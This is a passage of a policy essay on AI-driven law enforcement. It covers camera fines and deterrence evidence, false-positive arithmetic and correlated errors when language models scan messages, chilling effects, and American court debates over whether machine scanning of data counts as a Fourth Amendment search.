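New York chose a low penalty from the start. The state law that authorised the city's speed cameras in 2013 capped the fine at $50, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program*. NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024) explains that the fine should deter speeding without causing undue financial hardship, which is close to the economic argument for mild, frequent penalties. The low fine also has a practical reason, because the cameras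 do not photograph drivers and the ticket goes to the car's owner, whoever was driving.

The cut was still much smaller than the rise in detection. If officers stopped one in every 1,000 drivers who sped past a school and gave each the cheapest ticket, $178 with the surcharge, the expected penalty would be about 18 cents per speeding trip. With a camera that records every speeding car and a $50 ticket for each, the expected penalty would be $50, about 280 times as much, even though the ticket costs 72 per cent less.

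The small fine seems to be enough to deter most drivers. NYC DOT reports that daily violations at the average camera location have fallen 94 per cent since the programme began, and that 74 per cent of vehicles with any violations have no more than two in a year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025) summarises a separate study that found 14 per cent fewer crashes.

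Some drivers keep speeding and paying the fines. Streetsblog NYC's *Super speeders and red light violators are less likely to get NYPD tickets* (2026) calls the $50 fine a slap on the wrist and criticises a state law that forbids insurers to charge more for vehicles with many camera violations. The city plans to treat these drivers more severely. A programme due to start in 2027 will require speed-limiting devices in repeat offenders' cars, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Automatic Speed Enforcement*.

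For about 30 years, California kept the full penalty for drivers caught by red-light cameras. It then allowed cities to adopt a lower penalty, mainly because the full one was so hard to impose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 720 (Ashby)* (2025), running a red light was a criminal violation, so the state had to prove beyond reasonable doubt who was driving, and some drivers covered their faces as they passed the camera. Several county courts were reluctant to enforce the tickets. Los Angeles switched its cameras off in 2011, partly because the council disliked the idea that the only people paying were those who did not know about the courts' reluctance.

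The new law lets cities send the owner a civil penalty, much like a parking ticket, based on the number plate. The bill originally set the penalty at $100. In the version that became law in October 2025, it ranges from $100 to $500, increasing with the number of violations in the past three years, according to BillTrack50 (2025). California had already moved towards civil penalties from speed cameras, which the legislator Laura Friedman said were "not about punishment", according to FOX 5 San Diego's *Speeding cameras could be deployed in California* (2023).

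The lower penalty came with weaker proof. The committee objected that a photo of a number plate shows only that a car was at a junction, which leaves the owner little chance to contest the violation. It recommended requiring video. A driver may prefer a $100 ticket that is hard to contest to a $500 one that is easy to contest, but innocent owners would have good reason to object.

Queensland, Australia, has raised speeding fines while adding speed cameras, the opposite of what the economic view recommends. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) reports that the state had about 20 fixed speed cameras in use in 2014, 50 or 60 in 2021 and over 100 by mid-2024. In July 2022 the state raised its speeding fines by between 29 and 136 per cent, as part of a plan to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries by 2050.

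These cases may overstate how often penalties will fall once AI reviews records. New York and California had to pass laws before their cities could use traffic cameras, so legislators had to set the fine for a camera ticket. An agency that runs a language model over files it already holds may need no new law, so legislators may never reconsider the penalty. For example, a visa holder with an old arrest can now lose the visa because of continuous checks, and nobody had to vote on whether that penalty was still appropriate.

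### Higher fines and penalty points in Queensland

Queensland's reform shows the effect of harsher penalties when the number of cameras stays about the same. Before July 2022, someone driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit paid A$183 and received one demerit point. The state then moved these drivers into a higher band, with a fine of A$431 and three points. Drivers can lose their licence if they collect 12 points in three years, so four such offences were now enough instead of twelve. In every other band, the fine rose but the points stayed the same.

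Gauriot and Wisniewska studied nearly 150,000 offences that fixed cameras recorded in the 150 days before and after the reform. They looked at how many drivers committed another speeding offence within a year. To separate the reform's effect from gradual trends, they fitted one line to the results before the reform and another to the results after it, then measured the gap between the lines on 1 July. The drivers on either side of that date had similar ages and driving records.

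Among drivers who had exceeded the limit by 11 or 12 km/h, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points from 34.8 per cent, or by about 13 per cent. Among the rest, whose fines rose by A$104 to A$435, it fell by 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The extra points probably mattered more than the extra money, but the study cannot fully separate the two effects because the fine for the 11–12 km/h band also more than doubled, the largest proportional increase of any band. The result is based on people who had just received a ticket, so it is weaker evidence about drivers in general. In a survey a year after the reform, two thirds of drivers could not correctly identify the new lowest speeding band.

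The study did not measure what happens when detection rises, but it suggests that a state could lower old fines without losing much deterrence. If an extra A$156 did little to stop drivers from speeding again, cutting the fine by A$156 would probably do little harm. This infers the effect of a cut from the effect of an increase, and it may not hold for very large cuts.

The points also gave people a reason to blame someone else. Queensland sends a camera ticket to the car's registered owner, who has 28 days to name another driver. Fixed cameras photograph the driver's face, but mobile cameras may photograph the car from behind. After the reform, owners became more likely to name someone else when a mobile camera had recorded their car at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit. The increase was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or 30 to 60 per cent of the earlier rate. There was no clear increase in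 the other speed bands, where only the fine had changed.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reoffending. The jump on 1 July was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was significant for many other choices of time period. The records also cannot show which owners lied, and some may have tried harder to name the real driver once three points were at stake. But the same incentive to lie would exist wherever software can link an offence to an account or a household without showing which person committed it, and a milder penalty would weaken that incentive.

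### Certainty and severity

Research on crime in general also finds that the chance of capture deters people more than the size of the penalty. Cesare Beccaria, an eighteenth-century Italian reformer, argued that punishment should above all be certain. The criminologist Daniel Nagin refines this in *Deterrence*, concluding that the certainty of being caught matters most.

*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews economics research, mainly from the previous 20 years. It finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment, though it describes the evidence for deterrence as mixed. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively conclude that states might reduce crime by shortening prison sentences and spending the savings on police.

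Traffic studies give some idea of how much detection and the severity of penalties each affect drivers' behaviour. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation cites research in Oxnard, California, and Fairfax, Virginia, where red-light running fell by about 40 per cent after cameras were installed. In 14 cities that shut their cameras down, the rate of fatal red-light crashes was 30 per cent higher than researchers would have expected had the cameras stayed on. On severity, Gauriot and Wisniewska cite a study of Czech drivers in which receiving any ticket greatly reduced later speeding, while a higher fine had a small and uncertain additional effect.

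Severity clearly matters in some cases. Finland sets some fines according to income, and a 2026 study found that these fines strongly deterred extreme speeders. Another study compared drivers who received a discounted fine from a police officer with drivers who did not, and found that the harsher penalty reduced both later offences and crashes. So the evidence does not show that a state can cut every penalty to almost nothing, but it does suggest that a given increase in detection can make up for a larger cut in the fine than the simple formula *pf* implies. If so, the invented city could reduce its $500 fine to less than $20 and still deter as many hosts.

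Much of this research is about police officers and cameras, which people can see. An officer on a street corner can also interrupt a crime, which software that reads tax files or messages cannot do. People who have never heard of the software have no reason to change their behaviour. A state that wants the certainty of detection to deter people would therefore have to tell them about the software, as New York does with signs about its speed cameras. If it keeps the software secret, it will punish more people without deterring many more.

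### Why penalties stay high

A legislator who proposes a lower penalty has little to gain. It would help future offenders, but most of them do not expect to break the rule, and opponents can blame the legislator for the next serious offence. When California considered a $100 penalty for running a red light, a legislative committee noted that parking tickets in San Francisco could cost more and asked whether $100 was appropriate for an offence that had killed 1,245 people in the state between 2013 and 2022.

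Fines also bring in money that governments come to rely on. Toronto used its camera revenue to pay for a C$31.2 million crossing-guard programme and 18 traffic police officers. Limiting repeat tickets would have cost it an estimated C$520,000 each time it moved its mobile cameras. NYC DOT warns that a city that sets aside fine revenue for a particular purpose may try to keep violations high. San Diego seems to have kept violations high in the early years of its red-light cameras. One camera, at a junction with a single recorded collision, produced more than $6.7 million in fines, partly because the yellow light was unusually short.

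But a government that wants revenue will not always choose the highest fine. If the invented city catches half of its 10,000 hosts and keeps the fine at $500, nearly all of them will buy a licence and the city will collect little in fines. With a fine of $79, the expected penalty is $39.50, slightly less than the $40 a host saves by skipping the licence, so all the hosts would go on breaking the rule and the city would collect $395,000 a year. A low fine therefore does not prove good intentions. In New York, the sharp fall in violations is better evidence that the city was trying to stop people from speeding.

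Prosecutors have their own reason to resist lower penalties for crimes that can lead to prison, because the threat of a long sentence persuades defendants to plead guilty in return for a shorter one. A defendant who faces ten years in prison and thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of losing at trial can expect six years on average, so he may accept an offer of four. If the maximum were three years, he could expect only 1.8, and the prosecutor would have to offer less than that.

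Cheaper detection makes this threat more useful to prosecutors. If a court receives 1,000 cases a year and can try only 100, then 900 defendants have to plead guilty or go free. If AI review doubles the number of cases and the court's capacity stays the same, prosecutors need 1,900 guilty pleas. Long sentences help them get those pleas, so a rise in detection could make them oppose milder penalties more strongly just as the economic case for such penalties improves.

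### Ontario bans its cameras

Mass penalties can also cause a political reaction strong enough to change the law. Toronto began using 50 speed cameras in January 2020, nearly all of them near schools. By early 2025 it had 150, and in the first month with all of them working it issued 94,243 tickets, about 3,000 a day.

Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called speed cameras "a cash grab", and his government banned cities from using them. CP24's *Ford government passes bill banning municipal speed cameras in Ontario* (2025) reports that the legislature passed the ban by 69 votes to 41, with limited debate. It took effect on 14 November 2025. Ford said that voters had given him a mandate, although before the February election his party had promised only to make cities use the cameras for safety, not revenue. Police chiefs and Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children opposed the ban, so it is hard to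 tell how much of the public was angry at the cameras.

The province could have kept the cameras and cut the fine, or warned drivers before the first ticket. Instead it removed a cheap way to detect speeding and left speeding illegal, so Ontario went back to relying on police, who catch few offenders. Transport minister Prabmeet Sarkaria complained mainly about delay. He said the cameras did nothing to stop someone from speeding through a school zone, because the ticket arrived three weeks later.

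The results suggest he was wrong. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts* (2026) compares speeds at 104 former camera sites before and after the ban. The share of vehicles travelling at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0 to 8.1 per cent. In Ottawa, according to Global News, the share of drivers who obeyed the limit at the original camera sites had climbed from 16 to 87 per cent over four years. Early data showed more speeding there too after the cameras were turned off.

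Toronto's figures come from three-day studies with no comparison group of streets that never had cameras. It is also too early to say whether more people are dying. The city recorded 25 fatal collisions between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of the previous four years. Still, such a large change in speeds at so many sites is good evidence that the cameras had slowed drivers down. *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Toronto's mayor wants the cameras back. The province has committed C$210 million to speed bumps and other changes to the roads.

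A reaction like Ontario's is most likely when the penalties fall on large numbers of voters. Almost every constituency has many drivers, and each ticket reminds them of the policy. Visa holders cannot vote, and people who claim benefits are often too few or too unpopular to put electoral pressure on a government. Public anger may therefore do the least to reduce penalties for groups with little political power.

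## False accusations and discouraged lawful speech

Software that reads messages has to interpret what people meant, so it will sometimes accuse people who have done nothing wrong. When a state uses it on a whole population, even a low error rate produces many false accusations. People who fear being accused may stop saying or reading things that are legal.

### Fifty million people

Suppose a government reviews the messages of 50 million people for signs of an offence that one in 10,000 of them has committed. Its software flags 95 per cent of offenders and 0.5 per cent of innocent people (the false positive rate). It therefore flags 4,750 of the 5,000 offenders and about 250,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty, is just under 2 per cent.

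The software correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of the people it reviews. Its precision is low because innocent people outnumber offenders by 9,999 to one, so the half a per cent of innocent people it wrongly flags outnumber all the offenders by about 50 to one.

A flag is still useful as a lead, though not as proof of guilt. A flagged person is nearly 190 times as likely to be an offender as someone chosen at random. If an investigator who costs $40 an hour spent an hour on each flag, the government would pay about $10 million, or $2,100 for each offender found. That might be worth paying to find people planning bombings, but not people holding illegal garage sales.

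For 90 per cent of its flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag at most one in about 95,000 innocent people. To be 95 per cent confident that it met this standard, the government would have to test it on about 285,000 people known to be innocent and find that it flagged none of them.

The more rules the software checks each file against, the more innocent people it flags. If it has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent person under each of 300 rules, it will flag 78 per cent of innocent people at least once.

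The same arithmetic applies to tools already in use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 17.3 per cent of all defendants committed another violent offence, compared with 47 per cent of those the tool flagged. If only 2 per cent of all defendants had committed another violent offence, an equally accurate tool would have been correct for about 8 per cent of the people it flagged.

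### A second review

The government could run every flagged file through a second review. If the second review has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it will again flag about 4,510 of the 4,750 offenders but only 1,250 of the 250,000 innocent people, raising precision to 78 per cent.

Two similar models are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. They read the same words, so a joke that sounds like a threat to one will often sound like a threat to the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If each model wrongly flags a share *e* of innocent people, the share that both flag is

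*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is zero if the mistakes are unrelated and one if they are always the same. The table applies the formula to the 50 million people, assuming the same correlation between the offenders that each model misses.

| Correlation ρ | Innocent people flagged twice | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 3,700 | 55% |
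| 0.05 | 13,700 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 63,400 | 7% |
| 1 | 250,000 | 2% |

When a second AI model checks the first model's flags, even a small correlation between their errors lets through many more false positives than if their errors were independent. False positives are rare enough that two models with independent errors would hardly ever make the same one.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the mistakes in their written answers. Those models were wrong far more than 0.5 per cent of the time, so the correlation for a more accurate system could be quite different. Using models from different developers may not help much. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, while pairs from different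 families both accepted 8.9 per cent.

Better models might not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, versus the 33 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but a second model checking the first would catch a smaller share of them.

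Voting among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent.

A second review helps more if it uses different evidence. If a message seems to describe the sale of stolen goods, bank records may show whether anyone paid. A human reader may also make different mistakes than a model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. But a person who sees the model's answer first no longer judges independently, especially when overloaded with flags. Just Security warns that analysts may trust a model too much because it sounds confident even when the evidence is weak.

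### How well models judge speech

A false positive rate of 0.5 per cent looks optimistic for offences that depend on the meaning of words. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) used 3,263 tweets to test models on Germany's laws against insult and defamation. Two of the three researchers work for a German government office that develops technology for the security services. Annotators had classed about 13 per cent of the tweets as criminal by working through a series of legal questions.

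The best of four freely available models caught 74 per cent of the criminal tweets, but only 44.5 per cent of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the lawful tweets. At that rate, if only one tweet in 10,000 were criminal, about one flag in 1,900 would be correct. Ordinary messages would probably trigger fewer false flags than these tweets, and the models had their reasoning turned off, but 14 per cent is still far above 0.5 per cent.

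Further training on labelled tweets made a smaller model more selective. About 70 per cent of its flags were correct, but it missed 57 per cent of the criminal tweets.

The wording of the instructions also greatly affected the results. On a scale from zero to one that combines both kinds of error, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 when told only the names of the offences and 0.72 when led through the legal questions one by one with examples. A crude program that copied the label of the most similar tweet scored 0.64. Two police forces that gave the same model different instructions could therefore accuse quite different people.

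Models often mistake offensive speech for illegal speech. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, asked six older models whether social media posts broke one part of Germany's law against inciting hatred. The models caught at least 89 per cent of the posts that did, but only 28 to 37 per cent of the posts they flagged were violations. Most of the models wrongly flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a different part of the law covers.

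Von Cossel then split the offence into its legal elements, such as whether a post attacks a protected group and whether it could disturb the public peace. The models answered yes or no for each element, and a simple program combined the answers. With the three best models, 80 to 86 per cent of flagged posts were illegal, and the system caught 82 to 89 per cent of all illegal posts. A legal researcher built the system in about eight hours, so an agency has little reason to use the crude method.

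The improvement may be smaller in practice. Most of the answers counted as correct came from people without legal training. In a sample that a legal expert labelled, at most 62 per cent of flags were correct, though the sample contained only nine illegal posts. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method.

People disagree about borderline speech too. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had people and models choose between offensive posts shown in pairs. The models made the same choice as the person 75 to 95 per cent of the time on the pairs that took them the least reasoning. On the pairs that took the most, agreement fell to 51 to 63 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A low false positive rate on easy messages is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on messages that people would argue over in court.

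### Records and repeated questions

Models with the same overall accuracy score can differ widely in how often they flag innocent people. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) used invented workplace records to test whether models could find employees who threatened their own company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an overall score of 0.80, but DeepSeek had a false positive rate of 2.1 per cent and referred three people for investigation, while Llama had a rate of 81.3 per cent and referred 41.

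Models can also give different answers to nearly identical questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average success rate fell to 85.8 per cent.

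GPT-6 Luna, the model that could read a billion short messages for a few thousand dollars, did much worse. It answered 74.8 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try and met the stricter standard for only 25.6 per cent of the groups. The researchers chose questions that some model had already failed, and more than half included a picture, so these figures can't be used as error rates for reading messages. They are better evidence about consistency, which matters because people who write much the same thing should receive the same treatment.

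Reducing reasoning to save money makes models less reliable. Gemini 3.6 Flash met the stricter standard for 44.7 per cent of the groups when it reasoned at length and for 8 per cent when it did not reason. Luna's results came from its highest setting, at which it wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning per question. Reasoning at that length would add over $770,000 to the cost of reading a billion messages.

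Asking the same model again corrects only some mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the failures under the stricter standard came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four systems on questions about legal documents under 12 conditions. Even when a system gave the same answer all 12 times, the answer was wrong in 8 to 20 per cent of cases.

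For some uses, nobody can measure the error rate. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone as a likely attacker and no attack follows, the model may have been wrong or something may have prevented the attack. An agency could run such a system for years without learning how many innocent people it had flagged.

### What false accusations do to deterrence

As in the example of the builders, wrongful fines also weaken deterrence. If the state punishes offenders with probability *p* and law-abiding people with probability *q*, a risk-neutral person offends when

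*g* > (*p* − *q*)*f*.

In the city with unlicensed hosts, suppose skipping the licence saves a host $40, the fine is $500 and the city catches 10 per cent of offenders. The expected fine for skipping is $50, so a host should buy the licence. But if the city also fines 3 per cent of licensed hosts by mistake, a host who obeys the law still expects to lose $15. Skipping the licence then adds only $35 to his expected fines, less than the $40 he saves, so he skips it. The city could restore deterrence by raising the fine above $571, but licensed hosts fined by mistake would then pay even more.

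The effect almost disappears when the state reviews a whole population for a rare offence. If the government punished everyone its software flagged among the 50 million, *p* would be 95 per cent and *q* only 0.5 per cent. Deterrence would be almost as strong as if the software made no mistakes, although about 98 per cent of the people punished would be innocent. A government that cared only about deterrence would have little reason to protect them, so the case for protecting them has to rest on the injustice to each of them.

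Mistakes weaken deterrence more if they fall mainly on one group, because someone whose file makes him look guilty whatever he does has less to gain from obeying the law. In the Broward County data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of white defendants and 14.2 per cent of Black defendants. On average, the Black defendants had 1.8 times as many of the risk factors COMPAS counts as the white defendants did.

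### Lawful things people stop doing

People can protect themselves from false accusations by staying well within the law. Polinsky and Shavell describe how people take more care than a rule requires when officials might misjudge their care. For speech, this means avoiding lawful remarks that software might mistake for unlawful ones. Giving up lawful conduct for fear of being watched or wrongly penalised is called a chilling effect.

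Suppose a joke has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to an investigation that would cost the writer $2,000 in legal fees and lost work. The expected cost is $10, so he will share the joke only if doing so is worth more than $10 to him. A warning about a corrupt official carries the same risk, but most of its benefit goes to other people. Someone who considers only his own interests may therefore stay silent when the public would gain a great deal from hearing him.

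The chilling effect of surveillance on speech is hard to measure because nobody can count what people did not say. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of the US Army's surveillance of civilians argued that it discouraged free speech. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue over a "subjective 'chill'" without claiming a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Wikipedia page views to look for evidence that surveillance discourages lawful reading. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures made the National Security Agency's internet monitoring widely known. Penney chose 48 English articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and nuclear enrichment. He asked 415 people to rate the topics, to confirm that readers would regard them as sensitive. He then fitted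 separate trend lines to the articles' monthly page views before and after the disclosures.

Views fell by about 30 per cent at the point where the two lines met. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary of the study, adds that views fell further for the topics people had rated most sensitive, as one would expect if readers were afraid. Penney also found that the longer-term trend changed, which suggested a lasting effect.

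The sudden drop is better evidence than the trend. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the data covered only desktop computers, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That shift could explain a slow decline but not a large fall in a single month. The size of the effect is less certain, because a similar study of Google searches for sensitive terms found a fall of only 5 per cent. Penney's data also end in August 2014, too early to show whether readers eventually got used to surveillance.

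Evidence of longer-lasting harm comes from East Germany, where the Stasi, the secret police, used a large network of informers. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared places on either side of administrative borders, where the number of informers differed but other conditions were probably similar. This helps rule out the possibility that the Stasi sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state. They found that after Germany reunified in 1990, people in areas that had had more informers still trusted one another and public institutions less.

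Stasi informers could be colleagues or friends, so their victims had good reason to distrust the people around them. Software that reads messages gives people less reason to suspect their neighbours, though it could still damage their trust in the state. Both studies concern older methods of surveillance. They show that monitoring can change lawful behaviour and trust, but not how much AI review would add to these effects.

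How an agency uses the software may matter as much as what it can read. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* cites a new book by Penney, which lists uncertainty among the factors that strengthen chilling effects. If people don't know which words trigger a flag, they have to avoid a much wider range of lawful remarks.

### Breaking a law before changing it

The same essay argues that near-complete enforcement would stop societies from correcting bad laws. Its examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use. Both were once illegal and most people considered them immoral, but people came to accept them before the law changed. Opinions could shift because some people broke the law and others saw that the feared harm did not follow. If AI surveillance had caught or deterred those people, the essay says, others could not have learned from their example.

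Supporters of strict enforcement can reply that it exposes bad laws sooner. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew of no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. Suppose a fifth of adults break a drug law and the police catch one in 100 of them. Only one adult in 500 faces a penalty, so most voters never feel the law's effects and it can survive for decades. If the state caught every offender, including the children of judges and legislators, a fifth of adults would have a strong reason to demand repeal.

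But strict enforcement does not always lead people to reconsider the law itself, as when Ontario banned speed cameras and kept its speed limits.

This reply works best for rules that people from every part of society break and that carry small penalties. It fails for laws against same-sex relationships, which most people had no wish to break. Full enforcement of those laws would have punished an unpopular minority without troubling the majority.

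Successful deterrence can also hide the harm a law does. If almost everyone obeys because the software would catch them, the state punishes few people and voters see little to object to. Enforcement statistics omit people who gave up a forbidden relationship out of fear, and their neighbours never see that the relationship would have harmed nobody.

The essay goes too far in concluding that social progress would become impossible. People can learn from places where the conduct is already legal, as Americans did when states legalised marijuana one at a time. They can also campaign against a law while obeying it. But someone who argues for legalising a drug uses many of the same words as someone who sells it, so software that confuses the two could also discourage lawful campaigning.

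## Whether a machine's reading counts as a search

People may censor themselves because software reads their messages, even if no official sees them. American courts have not settled whether reading by software is a search under the Fourth Amendment.

Suppose software reads a million records and shows an officer three. If this doesn't count as a search, no judge has to approve it. If it counts as a search of the three records, the officer normally needs a warrant. If it counts as a search of all million, it is probably unlawful even with a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unlimited searches.

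### Three ways to measure a search

Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, considers three things that could determine how much the officer searched:

- the size of the database, since the software went through all of it
- the filter setting, which is the condition a record must meet before the software reports it
- the output, which is the list the officer receives

The filter setting and the output often, but not always, lead to the same answer. Suppose an officer asks which of a firm's 20 employees stayed away from a union meeting. The software lists 17 names, so the officer also learns that the other three attended. If courts counted only the output, those three would have no complaint, even though the officer may have wanted to know about them all along.

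In the *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in *Chatrie* in support of the government, Kerr chooses the filter setting. He thinks a search depends on what information a person gets to observe, whether the output states it or only implies it. When a filter checks a record, finds no match and moves on, nobody sees what the record contains, just as trying a key that does not turn shows nobody what is behind the door.

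He also relies on Supreme Court rulings about drug dogs and chemical tests for drugs. The Court does not treat a dog's sniff of a suitcase as a search. If the dog does not react, the police learn only that the suitcase probably contains no drugs. They learn even less when they find out that a phone somewhere in the world was not near a particular credit union.

Kerr's other main reason is that the size of a database depends on how a company chooses to store its records. Google kept everyone's Location History together, but it could have kept a separate file for each town. The police would have received the same records either way and would probably not have known the difference.

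His measure still restricts the police. He would require geofence warrants to be limited to a period around the crime and an area around the scene. A warrant for every phone in a city over a month would fail, even if the police went on to examine only a few phones.

### A search of 592 million accounts

The federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, instead treated the whole database as having been searched. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), investigators looking into the robbery of a postal worker obtained a geofence warrant covering one hour and an area of about 98,000 square metres. To find the phones inside that area, Google had to go through all 592 million accounts with Location History switched on.

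The judges held that this made the warrant a general warrant, which names an offence and lets officials decide whom and where to search. British officials' use of such warrants was a main reason for the Fourth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes the court as calling the process "general, exploratory rummaging". The judges accepted that the results might be narrow but said that the search itself was broad. On this reasoning no geofence warrant can be valid, because even a request covering one doorway for one minute would require Google to search the same 592 million accounts. The defendants still lost, because the officers had relied on their warrant in good faith.

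The Fifth Circuit's second objection was that investigators had no particular suspect in mind. Kerr answers that the Supreme Court allowed this in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), where police had a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify protesters. He adds that if the police need a warrant for location data, they must have some way to get one.

Kerr has the stronger argument about size. If Google had stored its data town by town, the same warrant would have involved a few thousand accounts instead of 592 million, and nobody would have had more privacy. The objection about suspects is harder to dismiss. Officers searching a newspaper's photographs see people who were at a public protest, whereas a geofence can expose what innocent people were doing in their own homes.

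In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court took an approach close to Kerr's. Police investigating a fatal house fire had asked Google who had searched for the house's address in the two weeks before the fire. Google runs such requests against billions of records, and this one led to five IP addresses. The court found that the narrow search terms made the search far less intrusive, so the size of the database did not make the warrant invalid.

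The Supreme Court could have settled the disagreement in *Chatrie*. Before the ruling, Kerr suggested in a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"*, that settling it would be one of the easier ways to decide the case. The Court held only that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's data. It did not decide whether they had also searched the hundreds of millions of people whose records Google scanned but did not hand over.

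Each side can find some support in the opinion. The word "acquired" suggests that a search begins when officers receive something. But the majority also thought it mattered that officers could pick what they wanted from an all-encompassing database.

### Filtered dragnets

The legal scholar Jane Bambauer, in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, argues that some scans of everyone's data protect privacy better than ordinary police work does. She calls a scan a filtered dragnet if it meets three conditions:

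- The police start from a known crime and look for the person responsible, instead of starting from a person and looking for a crime.
- The software reports nobody unless it has strong grounds, amounting at least to probable cause.
- The software withholds details that are unlikely to matter to the investigation.

Her model is the police dog, whose nose could in principle reveal what is in someone's bag, how healthy he is and whom he has recently met. The police learn only whether the dog has detected contraband or a scent from a crime scene, because they have trained it to react to nothing else. DNA matching and software that detects known images of child sexual abuse work in a similar way.

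Police now rely mostly on witnesses, confessions and physical searches, which lead them to suspect many innocent people. A good match can clear those people before an officer questions them or searches their homes. Bambauer also cites work by the legal scholar Bennett Capers suggesting that such tools could help communities that are both underprotected and overpoliced. She thinks banning the tools outright would be irresponsible.

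Bambauer does not think filtered dragnets are safe under present law. In 1984 Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could instantly detect whether a person was carrying cocaine, and warned that police could drive through a neighbourhood and identify every home that contained the drug. Bambauer shares his alarm, but for her the danger is tyranny. Like Stuntz, she thinks broad criminal laws give officials too much power, and she argues that only the low chance of detection has made this tolerable. She would allow filtered dragnets if courts also limited criminal punishment to conduct that people widely regard as heinous and required officials to enforce the law evenly. She admits that this would be a lot to expect of judges.

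Her second condition is hard to meet. If the robber was one of the 19 users on Google's first list in *Chatrie*, a user picked at random from that list had about a 5 per cent chance of being the robber, which is well short of probable cause.

### The objection to being read at all

Kerr thinks software that reads a message and reports nothing has not intruded on the writer. Ferguson (2024), in *Digital Rummaging*, would instead treat the rummaging itself as the harm, and he argues that judges ask the wrong questions when they look for trespass or a reasonable expectation of privacy. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the Harvard Law Review, raises the related concern that a scan for suspicious patterns examines everyone, including people who show no sign of wrongdoing.

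That note still accepts such scans if they resemble a dog sniff. The software must stay out of constitutionally protected areas, recognise only illegal activity and raise few false alarms, and no person may see private information until the software has found something.

An official can change what a language model looks for by typing a sentence, whereas retraining a drug dog takes weeks or months. People who know this may reasonably guard what they write, even if the model's current instructions do not concern them. A defender of scanning can say that people really fear a police visit after a message is flagged, and that an innocent person would have little reason to mind a filter that looked only for stolen credit card numbers and never made a mistake. This argument is persuasive as long as the filter keeps looking for the same thing.

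Software can also harm someone without any person reading the message, for example by adding the writer to a no-fly list. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court raised this possibility while reviewing how agencies handle messages collected under Section 702, the programme aimed at foreigners abroad. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a note in the Texas Law Review, the court in 2023 let the National Security Agency treat automatic labelling and organising of messages as "processing", which is exempt from the rules for searches. Software goes beyond processing if it shows information to a person or uses it for an investigation. The court approved a similar CIA tool in 2024.

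This rule improves on Kerr's test of human observation because it also covers a machine that acts on what it reads. But it still allows an agency's software to read and label every message the agency holds.

### A search for people planning fraud

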